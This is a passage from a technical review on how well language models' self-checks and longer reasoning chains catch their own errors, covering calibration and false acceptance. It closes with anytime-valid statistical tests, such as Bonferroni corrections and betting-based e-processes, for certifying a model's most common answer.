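Passing repeated checks can multiply an answer's odds of being right by at most 1/s, which is five in this example. A single check that accepted every right answer and 20% of wrong ones would raise the odds by the same factor. The maximum reliability is lower on harder questions. If only 10% of the candidates are right before checking, an answer that passes every check has at most a 36% chance of being right. A model that counted each pass as independent evidence would still become almost certain of its answer, and most of that confidence would be unsupported.

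A longer search is more likely to find a wrong answer that passes every check. Suppose a model cannot answer a question correctly, a single check accepts 5% of its wrong candidates, and 1% of them pass no matter how often the check is repeated. Repeating the check can then lower the false-acceptance rate from 5% to 1%, but no further. If the candidates are independent, a search of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one that always passes, and a search of 100 has a 63% chance. Repeated checks by the same model reject the other candidates, so the search continues until it finds one that always passes or reaches its limit.

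In the example with unanswerable questions, unlimited checks of this kind would lower the error rate among answers given after twenty tries from 42% to only 16%, even if they never rejected a right answer that had passed once. Two independent checks lowered it to 5%.

Han's results are theoretical and have been tested only on synthetic data. The estimation methods recovered the correlations Han had built into the simulations. This shows that the methods work, but not that real models behave this way. Measuring the correlation for a real model should take fairly little effort. A developer needs wrong answers that the model itself produced and at least two verdicts on each.

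The ceiling on reliability from repeated checks is much harder to measure. Han simulated one case where 10% of errors always passed and another where the same 10% passed 97% of the time. Unlimited checks would give 91% reliability in the first case and 100% in the second. The two cases looked almost identical with five verdicts per answer, but Han could distinguish them with fifty.

### Whether models miss their own mistakes

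A model that accepts its own wrong answer may be prone to accepting wrong answers in general, or it may be especially likely to miss its own errors. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations using six small open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. When the models judged their own answers in a fresh context, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average. Each model then judged the wrong answers of all six, without being told which model had produced them.

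All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how persuasive each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the checker had produced it. A checker that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

Part of the effect arises because models generally prefer their own answers, whether right or wrong. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this preference was on average 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, but the difference was clear in only three of the six models.

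Hiding a model's original answer did not make its check independent. Jin and colleagues had models retry 1,503 questions they had got wrong, without showing them their earlier answers. The models gave the right answer in 8% of cases and the same or a compatible wrong answer in 76%. When the models used their own verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

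These models are small, and the questions were unusually hard to check. In a comparison of five models, the false-acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images than on medical ones. The rates are therefore weak evidence about frontier models answering text questions.

Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in text models, which gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checks by a model of another family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more of each other's errors they accepted. The stronger reasoning models gained almost nothing from self-checks. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

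Han's model suggests why this matters. If a reasoning model has really checked its work before answering, its remaining errors are the ones that its checks tend to miss, so another check faces the hardest cases. (Many of these phrases may introduce no real check, since most reflections leave the answer unchanged.)

Using a different model does not make the checks fully independent either. Han cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine frontier models from seven families, acting as judges, together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

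### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

The mistakes that better models still make are more convincing. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the checkers showed the same trend, while their acceptance of right solutions changed little.

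Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its whole solution looks sound.

They also found that checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, 39% of the verdicts that rejected a correct solution contained a mistake in the checker's own working. Such a check is a second attempt at the problem, so a model checking its own solution may repeat its original mistake.

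Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, kept the checker fixed and varied the size of the model that answered. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion, after which the rate leveled off.

On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the checker cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 42% to about 5%. GPT-4.1 was also too strict. It rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which means it rejected about 15% of the right ones. Even so, passing its check multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 17. In Han's worked example, an increase that large would take four or five passes.

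Running the same checker again does not show how many errors it has missed. In another experiment, Rajput and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check a small model's answers while they retrained the small model on corrections. By the checker's count, about 3% of the answers that reached the user were wrong, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%.

### Checking proofs in advanced mathematics

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of repeated and longer checks. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours judging all 1,860 steps, and counted a step as right only if it was correct and properly justified.

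The researchers then tried two ways of giving a checker more computation. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20B scored about 60 out of 100 on a measure of how well it accepted correct steps and rejected wrong ones. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 such judgments did not meaningfully improve the score, but a single judgment at high effort scored 71. The quick checks seem to have kept missing the same errors, some of which a longer check could find. Because the experiment used a majority vote, it does not show what would happen if a step had to pass every check.

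The evidence on self-checking is less clear. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble catching Gemini's errors, so they may have been subtle. Claude Sonnet 4 leniently accepted most steps, whichever model had written them.

All three models judged their own steps correctly more often than they wrote them correctly, and Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a checker that accepted every step would be right about exactly as many steps as the model had written correctly, so the result shows only that the models rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

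Newer models still mostly repeat the same verdict when they recheck an answer. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) tests models on research-level proofs in theoretical computer science. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time. Unanimity is reasonable when a proof is right, but verdicts that nearly always agree give little help in telling which accepted proofs are right. Critiques by a different model did much better, scoring a right proof above a wrong one about 85% to 90% of the time.

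*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open models were up to about 10% less accurate than frontier models at judging competition proofs, and up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again. Repeating a check can average out this random variation, but as checkers become more consistent, a larger share of their remaining errors will be ones that repetition cannot remove.

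### When self-checks separate right from wrong

A model's check of its own answer can still be useful, especially the first time. In *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026), a self-check improved the scores of every model tested. Many questions required judging several legal statements at once. The paper suggests that the models' errors often came from inconsistent answers rather than gaps in legal knowledge, and rereading can reveal such inconsistencies.

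How well self-checks identify right answers varies by task and model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared self-checks with a confidence score based on token probabilities. For several models, the self-check was much better at identifying right answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. It was unreliable on TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception is likely to repeat it when checking its answer. For one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, the self-check was weak or harmful on both tests.

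*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) provides more direct evidence of this overlap. Among a model's wrong answers to trivia questions, its initial confidence in an answer predicted its later verdict on that answer fairly well, with a score of 0.74 where 0.5 is chance. The check therefore partly repeated information already contained in the initial confidence, and a system that counted both would count some of the same evidence twice.

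Repeated checks are more promising if each one examines something different. The best method in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) checks a whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as any check finds an error. An error that looks harmless in the full proof may stand out when the model reads only a few lines. However, rules that require every check to pass also reject more correct proofs, as *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) notes. Varying the instructions can also help. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* used specialized prompts aimed at smaller models' typical failures, which raised their accuracy by up to 9.1%.

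Jin and colleagues achieved a similar improvement without a second model or any outside evidence. Their method has the model answer the question again, identify a visible detail that would distinguish the two answers, and look for that detail in the image with both answers hidden. An ordinary self-check accepted about 84% of right answers and 73% of wrong ones, so passing it multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 1.15. The new method accepted about 62% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, which raised the factor to 1.57. It is still a weak check, and on one of the five datasets it was no better overall than an ordinary one.

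## What happens to errors and confidence when a model is made to think longer

A model can also use extra computation to produce a longer chain of thought before it answers. Studies of how this affects confidence seem to contradict each other, largely because they make two different comparisons. Some compare long and short chains on different questions, while others have a model think longer about the same question.

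### Why long chains often come with low confidence

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) recorded chain length, accuracy and stated confidence on two sets of science questions. Longer chains were less accurate, and the models, especially DeepSeek-R1, stated lower confidence after them. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a strong negative correlation between chain length and confidence on problems with many solutions, such as listing every course timetable that meets a set of constraints.

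Neither correlation shows that thinking lowers confidence, because models write longer chains on harder questions, where they are also less sure and less often right. The invented figures below are for a model that becomes more confident on every question when it gets a larger thinking budget.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 1,000 tokens, 90% confident | 5,000 tokens, 60% confident |
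| Large budget | 2,000 tokens, 95% confident | 10,000 tokens, 70% confident |

Within each row, the longer chain comes with lower confidence. Thinking makes the model less cautious, but a researcher who saw only one row might conclude the opposite. Comparing accuracy within a row is misleading in the same way, because long chains would look harmful even if thinking had no effect on accuracy.

These correlations show that the models' confidence partly reflects how hard a question is. In Zeng and colleagues' data, calibration showed no clear trend for reasoning chains under 10,000 tokens and got somewhat worse for the smaller models on longer chains.

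### How to vary thinking on the same question

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) sampled five answers to each question and sorted them by the length of their reasoning chains, so that they could compare short and long reasoning on the same question. In one test, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant statements about probabilities, and has to say how many fruits it has. With five such distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% among the shortest chains to 30% among the longest. This pattern did not appear when the researchers asked the model for more thinking. Confusion can itself lead to a long chain, because a model that gets confused by the distractions writes more before it answers.

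Changing the budget avoids this problem if it changes only the amount of thinking, which is hard to achieve. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens from GPT-5.1, but the model used 116 to 118 tokens each time. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) points out that the effort setting of the gpt-oss models also changes their instructions, so a change in behavior may not come from the longer chain. Low limits can cut a chain off halfway, and adding "Wait" extends it past the point where the model would have stopped.

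*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared forced and natural long reasoning chains from a 32-billion-parameter R1 model. Accuracy was about 54% for chains of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens. For chains about twice as long, it was 48% when the researchers forced the extra length and 47% when the model produced it naturally. The paper concludes that the decline is not an artifact of forcing. However, the longest natural chains probably came from harder questions, so the two declines may have different causes.

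Small differences in scores also call for caution. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models repeatedly on standard mathematics tests and found that scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on tests with only 30 or 40 problems, where one more right answer adds about 3 points.

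### Fourteen models on factual questions

The study by Zhao and colleagues, which includes the question about Mylopoulos's fellowship, is much larger. They used 800 short factual questions from SimpleQA, 600 questions resembling web searches from FACTS Parametric, and all 824 questions from FRAMES. The models had no access to outside sources. To make them think longer, they raised an effort setting or a token budget, or added "Wait" up to twelve times, depending on the model.

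Twelve of the 14 models were told to answer only if sure. The researchers removed this instruction for the other two, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, because with it those models declined more than 80% of the questions. Both models could still decline without the instruction, and GPT-5 mini often did.

More thinking did not consistently improve accuracy for most models. For example, o4-mini's accuracy barely changed when it used more than eight times as many tokens. The wrong-answer rate changed much more than accuracy did in these SimpleQA results.

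| Model | What the researchers changed | Change in wrong-answer rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Effort setting | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | Effort setting | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | Effort setting | +12 |
| GPT-5 | Effort setting | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Token budget | more than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | Effort setting | −4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Added "Wait" | more than −12 |

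With 800 questions, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about 5 points, so the larger changes are real. It is less clear that longer chains caused them. The biggest increases all involved an effort setting, which may change a model's behavior in other ways. Adding "Wait" lengthens the chain without changing the instructions, and none of the five models tested this way showed a consistent increase in wrong answers. But "Wait" may add little real thinking, because reflection rarely changes an answer.

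Most of the changes came from the models answering more or fewer questions. On SimpleQA, 95% of the new errors that gpt-oss-20b made at high effort were on questions it had declined at low effort, and the figure was over 85% on the other two sets. The models that improved did so mainly by declining more often. Of the errors that Grok-3 mini avoided at high effort, 93% became "I don't know" rather than a correct answer, as did 89% of those that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B avoided.

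An estimated four in five of the additional answers GPT-5 gave at higher effort were wrong. At low effort, it answered 41% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 15% wrongly. As effort increased, wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points, while its F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over those answered, stayed at about 52%. This implies that correct answers rose by only about 2 points and that the error rate among answers given rose from 26% to about 35%.

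Permission to abstain affects how much the error rate can rise with more thinking. When Zhao and colleagues tested other models without the instruction that allowed abstaining, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more than 70% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, and Qwen3-8B more than 90%. More thinking did not consistently lower these rates, but they had less room to rise.

Reasoning training may itself make models less willing to decline questions. Zeng and colleagues compared a chat model with 32 billion parameters to two reasoning models built on the same base. On two sets of factual questions, the chat model declined 2,492 questions, while the reasoning models declined 76 and 63. On questions that only the reasoning models answered, they were right 3% to 4% of the time, and the average gap between their confidence and accuracy was 65 to 72 percentage points. The much larger DeepSeek-R1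 was right on 11% of such questions.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested the same model, among others, on invented concepts such as "entermolecule chemistry" and counted every answer other than an abstention as an error. Raising gpt-oss-20b's effort did not increase its error rate on these questions, although some of its long chains ran into the token limit. An invented term may also suggest fewer plausible answers than a real person's career does.

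### Where the wrong answers appear in the chain

Zhao and colleagues also measured how far into the reasoning chain gpt-oss-20b's wrong final answers first appeared. On SimpleQA, the average was 46% of the way through at low effort and 17% at high effort. On FRAMES, it fell from 68% to 26%. The model then repeated the wrong answers, often inventing details to support them. The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias.

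These percentages are relative to chains of very different lengths, though. On SimpleQA, the chains were more than eight times as long at high effort. If a short chain has 100 tokens and a long one has 800, the wrong answer appears at token 46 in the short chain (46%) and token 136 in the long one (17%), which is about three times as late and past the point where the short chain would have ended. This is a rough estimate from averages, and the errors at the two settings mostly involve different questions. Still, it suggests that the long chains often reached a candidate that the short ones had not considered, then spent most of their length repeating it.

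### Why thinking cannot supply a missing fact

To explain why accuracy hardly improved, Zhao and colleagues consider what they call arbitrary facts, which no general pattern reveals, such as a stranger's birthday. In their mathematical version, the right answer A to a question c is equally likely to be any of m possible answers, and knowing the answers to other questions does not help.

Training leaves some information about A in the model p̂, or none. The chain T consists entirely of the model's own output, and the final answer R depends only on the question and the chain. Information can only be lost from one step to the next, so

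I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c),

where I is *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The result covers a single long chain as well as any number of separate samples.

A standard theorem, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy:

probability of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (I(A; p̂ | c) + log 2) / log m.

A birthday has m = 365 possible values. If the model contains no information about the date, the formula gives a failure rate of at least 88%. A random guess actually fails 99.7% of the time, so the limit is loose, but it also applies when the model has partial information. Identifying a birthday takes 8.5 bits of information. To be right half the time, a model must contain at least 3.3 of them, and thinking longer cannot supply any that are missing.

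The theorem alone does not imply that longer thinking causes more errors, because the minimum error rate rises only if the model also answers more often. If a model can get at most 20% of the questions right and answers 50% of them, it gets at least 30% wrong. If longer thinking leads it to answer 70%, that minimum rises to 50%. A model that recognized when it didn't know the answer could avoid these errors by abstaining, and the theorem does not rule out that longer thinking could help it do so.

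### Where extra thinking reduces errors

Most questions are easier for a model to answer than a stranger's birthday. One question in FRAMES asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. A model may have learned both dates and still need a few steps to connect them. Another asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning stopped after it worked out the new birth year, and it answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it reached the correct answer, Harold Wilson. When thinking longer kept this model from making an error on FRAMES, it gave the right answer 72% of the time and abstained the rest of the time.

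Some thinking is often better than none, even for simple facts. The table compares little or no thinking with brief thinking on SimpleQA for the six models that Zhao and colleagues tested both ways. The last two columns are calculated from the rates they report.

| Model | Wrong-answer rate, little or no thinking | Wrong-answer rate, brief thinking | Error among answers given, little or no thinking | Error among answers given, brief thinking |
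|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25% | 15% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82% | 41% | 85% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 48% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38% | 46% | 62% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 30% | 95% | 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49% | 33% | 92% | 91% |

The two GPT-5 models became more reliable. For the other four, the wrong-answer rate changed by 9 to 47 points, mainly because the models changed how often they answered. When they did answer, they were about as likely to be wrong as before.

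Brief thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer when it would otherwise have answered correctly. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes cases in which Qwen3 models answered a trivia question correctly without thinking and wrongly with it. These cases alone do not show that thinking is harmful overall, since it also corrects answers and two runs of a model can differ by chance.

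Longer thinking helped most clearly when the model could look things up. On 200 questions that require finding obscure web pages, GPT-5 mini with a search tool improved its accuracy from 41% to 53% when it thought longer, and its wrong-answer rate fell from 17% to 8%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the wrong-answer rate by more than 10 percentage points.

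Using the computation for separate chains also worked better than extending one. A majority vote over 15 chains lowered the wrong-answer rate of all five models that Zhao and colleagues tested, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and over 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Most of the improvement again came from abstention. When a model is guessing, its wrong answers probably differ from chain to chain, which splits their votes and can let "I don't know" win.

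### What happens to confidence

The wrong-answer rate shows how often a model was confident enough to answer, but not how confident it was. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) came closer to measuring this. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists label many of their findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The model had to guess each statement's label. On average, it overrated the experts' confidence by 6% without thinking and by 21% with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second set, about whether various substances and exposures cause cancer, the figure rose from 16% to 36% with 320 tokens.

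The experiment compares responses to the same questions, but it measures how sure the model thinks scientists are about a statement. A model could guess "high" while being quite unsure which label is right. The experiment therefore shows that a little thinking made the model overrate scientific evidence, but not that it made the model more confident in its own answers.

Accuracy rose and fell as the thinking budget grew, rather than falling steadily. The share of correct labels rose from 41.7% without thinking to 45.0% at a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Part of this swing may be noise, because the highest and lowest points of a long series are likely to be extreme partly by luck.

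*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy and stated confidence of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at three levels of thinking. On average across five question sets, accuracy and calibration improved with more thinking. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points from the lowest level to the highest, and calibration error fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly, but calibration error rose much more.

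They claim that longer thinking makes models more confident in their wrong answers. On questions that a model had answered wrongly at every level of thinking, they found that calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Calibration error on these questions equals the model's average confidence, because its accuracy is zero.

A perfectly calibrated model could produce the same result. Suppose that after a short chain, a model is 50% confident on each of 100 questions and gets 50 right. After a long chain, it is 80% confident on each and gets 80 right, including the original 50. It is perfectly calibrated both times, but its confidence on the 20 questions it got wrong twice has risen from 50% to 80%. The result for SimpleQA as a whole is better evidence of unsupported confidence because it includes the questions that the models got right.

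Guan and colleagues found the opposite trend when they interrupted chains on the same questions after a set number of reflections and asked for the solutions found so far. With more reflection, the models found a larger share of all the solutions and became less confident that their list was complete. When a problem has many solutions, each new one is a sign that the earlier list was too short, which gives the model a reason for doubt that it doesn't get when recalling a date. The models were still badly overconfident. On the timetabling problems, Qwen3-8B with long chains found only 10% of the solutions, and its calibration error was 77 points.

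The effect of extra thinking also depends on its purpose. Mei and colleagues gave each finished chain of reasoning to a fresh copy of the model, which then stated its confidence in the answer. When they told the copy to look for flaws, calibration on SimpleQA improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

### Thinking that favors the wrong clues

Longer thinking can also make a model rely on weaker evidence. Gema and colleagues had nine models predict the grades of 500 students from habits such as hours of study and sleep. Hours of study were the best predictor, correlating with the real grades at 0.73, while sleep correlated at about −0.10. Without thinking, Claude Opus 4's predictions correlated at 0.43 with study and 0.30 with sleep. With the largest thinking budget, these correlations were 0.22 and 0.57, and the correlation between its predictions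 and the real grades fell from 0.30 to 0.14.

The chain presumably contained a plausible argument that well-rested students do better, and the model had no data to test it against. When the prompt included 16 students with their grades, the correlation between predicted and real grades stayed between 0.62 and 0.64 at every budget. Not every model showed the decline. Three models, including Claude Opus 4, consistently got worse as the researchers asked for more thinking, but Qwen3-32B improved, and most of the others showed no clear trend.

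### Results from 2026 models

Nearly all of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. *HalluWorld* (2026) varied how much two newer models thought before answering questions about a simulated grid world whose true state the researchers knew. GPT-5.5's error rate was 4.8% both without thinking and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose only from 7.2% to 8.1% with thinking, but on questions about causes it rose from 20% to 27%.

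*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on reports of software bugs that did not exist and measured how often the model correctly left the code alone. The rate rose from 61.5% at low reasoning effort to 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the instructions had a much larger effect.

Neither experiment tests recall of facts, where the older models showed the largest increases in wrong answers. Both are therefore weak evidence about whether thinking for longer still leads newer models to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have abstained.

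### What the pattern means for the three views

The multiple-testing view best explains the results for several OpenAI models on factual questions. Longer search turned abstentions into answers that were mostly wrong, as in the calculation where half of the questions were unanswerable. But Grok-3 mini answered fewer questions when it searched longer, which could not happen if the acceptance rule stayed fixed. In that case, and in GPT-5's, where the error rate fell, thinking must also have changed the candidate answers or how strict the acceptance rule was, and the effect differs between models.

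Longer reasoning gathers evidence when there is some to find in the question, in facts the model can combine, or in search results. This fits the gains on FRAMES, on GPQA and with the search tool, and is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models are usually better calibrated than chat models. If longer reasoning also worked this way on simple recall, models should become more willing to say "I don't know" as their attempts to remember fail. A few did, but the largest changes were toward saying it less.

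The evidence for confirmation is weaker. The repeated wrong answers in gpt-oss-20b's chains support it, but the rise in confidence on questions that models always got wrong could have another cause. These experiments also compare final answers, so they don't show how confidence in a single candidate changes as a chain grows. In gpt-oss-20b, a longer search may first turn up a new wrong candidate, and repetition may then make the model confident in it. A stricter confidence threshold could compensate for the larger number of candidates, but repetition may raise a wrong answer's confidence above that threshold too.

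## Corrections for repeated looks: stricter thresholds and anytime-valid tests

The simplest way to allow for a long search is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the tolerated chance of a false acceptance by the number of looks. A developer who plans n looks and tolerates a total chance of α sets the threshold so that each look has a chance of at most α/n. For 20 looks and a total of 5%, that is 0.25% per look.

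On a question that the model cannot answer, a search of 20 independent candidates ends in a false acceptance 64% of the time if the rule accepts 5% of wrong ones. At 0.25%, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.0025)²⁰ = 4.9%.

### What the stricter threshold costs

A stricter threshold also rejects more right candidates. In the earlier example where half of the questions were unanswerable, the rule accepted 5% of wrong candidates and 90% of right ones. Suppose the rule accepts candidates that score above a threshold, and the scores of right and wrong candidates follow normal distributions with the same spread. Raising the threshold until only 0.25% of wrong candidates pass would then reduce the share of right ones that pass from 90% to 55%.

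How many right answers the stricter threshold loses depends on whether a rejected right answer can be scored again. If every try gets a fresh score, a search of up to 20 tries answers slightly more questions correctly, 49.7% instead of 47.4%, because fewer searches end early on a wrong candidate. The wrong-answer rate falls from 34.7% to 2.7%. The search takes longer, averaging 3.6 tries instead of 2.1 on an answerable question.

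If the same answer always gets the same score, further tries don't help. The right answer can then pass on at most 55% of the answerable questions, down from 90%. Models tend to repeat their verdict when they recheck an answer, so the real loss may be closer to this case.

### What Bonferroni needs to know

The correction works however the candidates depend on one another, because the chance of at least one false positive is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. It is stricter than necessary when the looks overlap, as they do when researchers repeatedly test accumulating trial data.

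Calculating the limit on the total chance of a false acceptance requires the rate at each look, which a developer would usually measure on separately drawn answers. Within a chain, though, the model writes its twelfth candidate after seeing eleven others fail, and it may have learned to avoid whatever got them rejected without getting any closer to the truth. If the rate is 0.25% for the first ten looks but 1% for the last ten, the limit on the total is 12.5%, instead of the 5% it would be if the rate stayed at 0.25%. To check for such a rise, the developer would have to measure the rate on late candidates, after as many rejections in the same chain.

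The developer also has to fix the number of looks in advance. One way around this is to give the first look half of the tolerated error, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and the j-th look 1/(j(j + 1)). The total then never exceeds the tolerated error, however long the search runs, but late looks become very strict. With a total tolerance of 5%, the twentieth look may accept only about one in 8,400 wrong candidates.

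### Testing by betting

An *e-process* also allows any number of looks. It is the running wealth of a gambler who starts with $1, cannot borrow, and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, every bet is fair or unfavorable, so the gambler's wealth cannot grow on average. The gambler may use past results to decide how much to stake but must place each bet before seeing the next result. A large fortune is evidence that the null hypothesis is false.

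*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this into a test. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching $20, and call the chance of this q. The gambler's average final wealth is then at least 20 × q dollars. It cannot exceed the starting $1, so q is at most 1/20. This bound holds for any number of bets. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid* because its guarantee holds whenever the experimenter decides to stop.

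For example, suppose the null hypothesis is that a model gives a particular answer to a question at most half the time. The gambler bets half the current wealth, at even odds, that the next sample will give that answer. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
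| Wealth ($) | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 8.54 | 12.81 | 19.22 | 28.83 |

With α at 5%, the test stops when the wealth reaches $20. The wealth is just under $20 after ten samples, and the eleventh raises it to $28.83. If the third sample had not been a miss, the test would have stopped after eight.

### Certifying the most common answer

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, use betting to decide when to stop sampling answers for a vote. Their method tests a single answer that the user must choose before sampling. The null hypothesis is that some other answer is at least as common, so the chosen answer can pass without a majority.

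The gambler bets on the chosen answer against its most common rival so far. Wealth rises when a sample gives the chosen answer, falls when it gives the rival, and stays the same when it gives anything else. The bet alone is not enough, because the most common answer may not have appeared yet. An answer that the model gives 20% of the time has an 11% chance of being absent from ten samples. CITE therefore also calculates a lower limit on the chosen answer's share and an upper limit on the share of any answer not yet seen, and it does not stop until the lower limit is higher than the upper limit. CITE splits the tolerated error equally among the bet and the two limits, so with a tolerance of 5%, the wealth has to reach $60.

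Ota and colleagues prove that if the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ever certifying the chosen answer is at most the tolerated error. This holds no matter when sampling stops or how many different answers the model can give.

The test of CITE used simulated searches, made by resampling 1,000 answers per question from Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b. When the target was the second most common answer, CITE almost never certified it. The highest certification rate for any question, across all the methods compared, was 5.2%, against a tolerance of 5%. When the target was the most common answer, CITE certified it within 64 samples in 72% of Qwen3-30B's searches on AIME 2026, and within 1,024 samples in 94%.

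In these experiments, the researchers knew the most common answer from the full set of samples. A real user would have to pick a target another way, such as by drawing one extra sample that does not count toward the test. Ota and colleagues leave open whether a test that follows the current leading answer could be as fast.

### When the most common answer is wrong

CITE can certify a wrong answer, because it certifies only that an answer is the model's most common one. On one science problem from FrontierScience-Olympiad, Qwen3-30B's most common answer was 6.49, and CITE certified it after about 24 samples on average. The correct answer is 6.98, but the certificate was valid because the model gave 6.49 more often than any other answer, by a margin of 63 percentage points. On an AIME problem whose correct answer is 393, every sample gave 243, and CITE certified that answer after nine samples.

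Such cases were not rare. Qwen3-30B's most common answer was right on 24 of the 30 AIME problems but on only one of the ten science problems. On AIME, answers that CITE certified fastest were no more likely to be right: the most common answer was wrong on two of the ten problems certified fastest and on four of the other twenty. The experiments also included emergency-room cases, in which the model had to judge how urgently a patient needed care and where the patient should go next. In many of these, all of Qwen3-30B's samples agreed, often on a wrong answer.

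The models had little chance to reason, because Ota and colleagues told Qwen3-30B to solve each mathematics and science problem in under 100 tokens and told gpt-oss-20b not to show its reasoning. With normal chains of thought, the most common answer would probably be right more often. But more samples would still only make it more certain which answer the model gives most often, which Ota and colleagues themselves distinguish from whether that answer is correct.

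### Votes in which no answer is chosen in advance

Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, remove the need to choose a target by opening a separate betting account for each answer when it first appears. The null hypothesis for each answer is that the model gives it at most half of the time, as in the worked run above.

Any account could produce a false positive, so the method divides the tolerated error among the answers in order of appearance, using the same shares of a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on. With a total tolerance of 10%, the first answer's account must reach $20, the second's $60 and the third's $120. The chance of ever certifying an answer without a majority is then at most 10%, however many answers appear.

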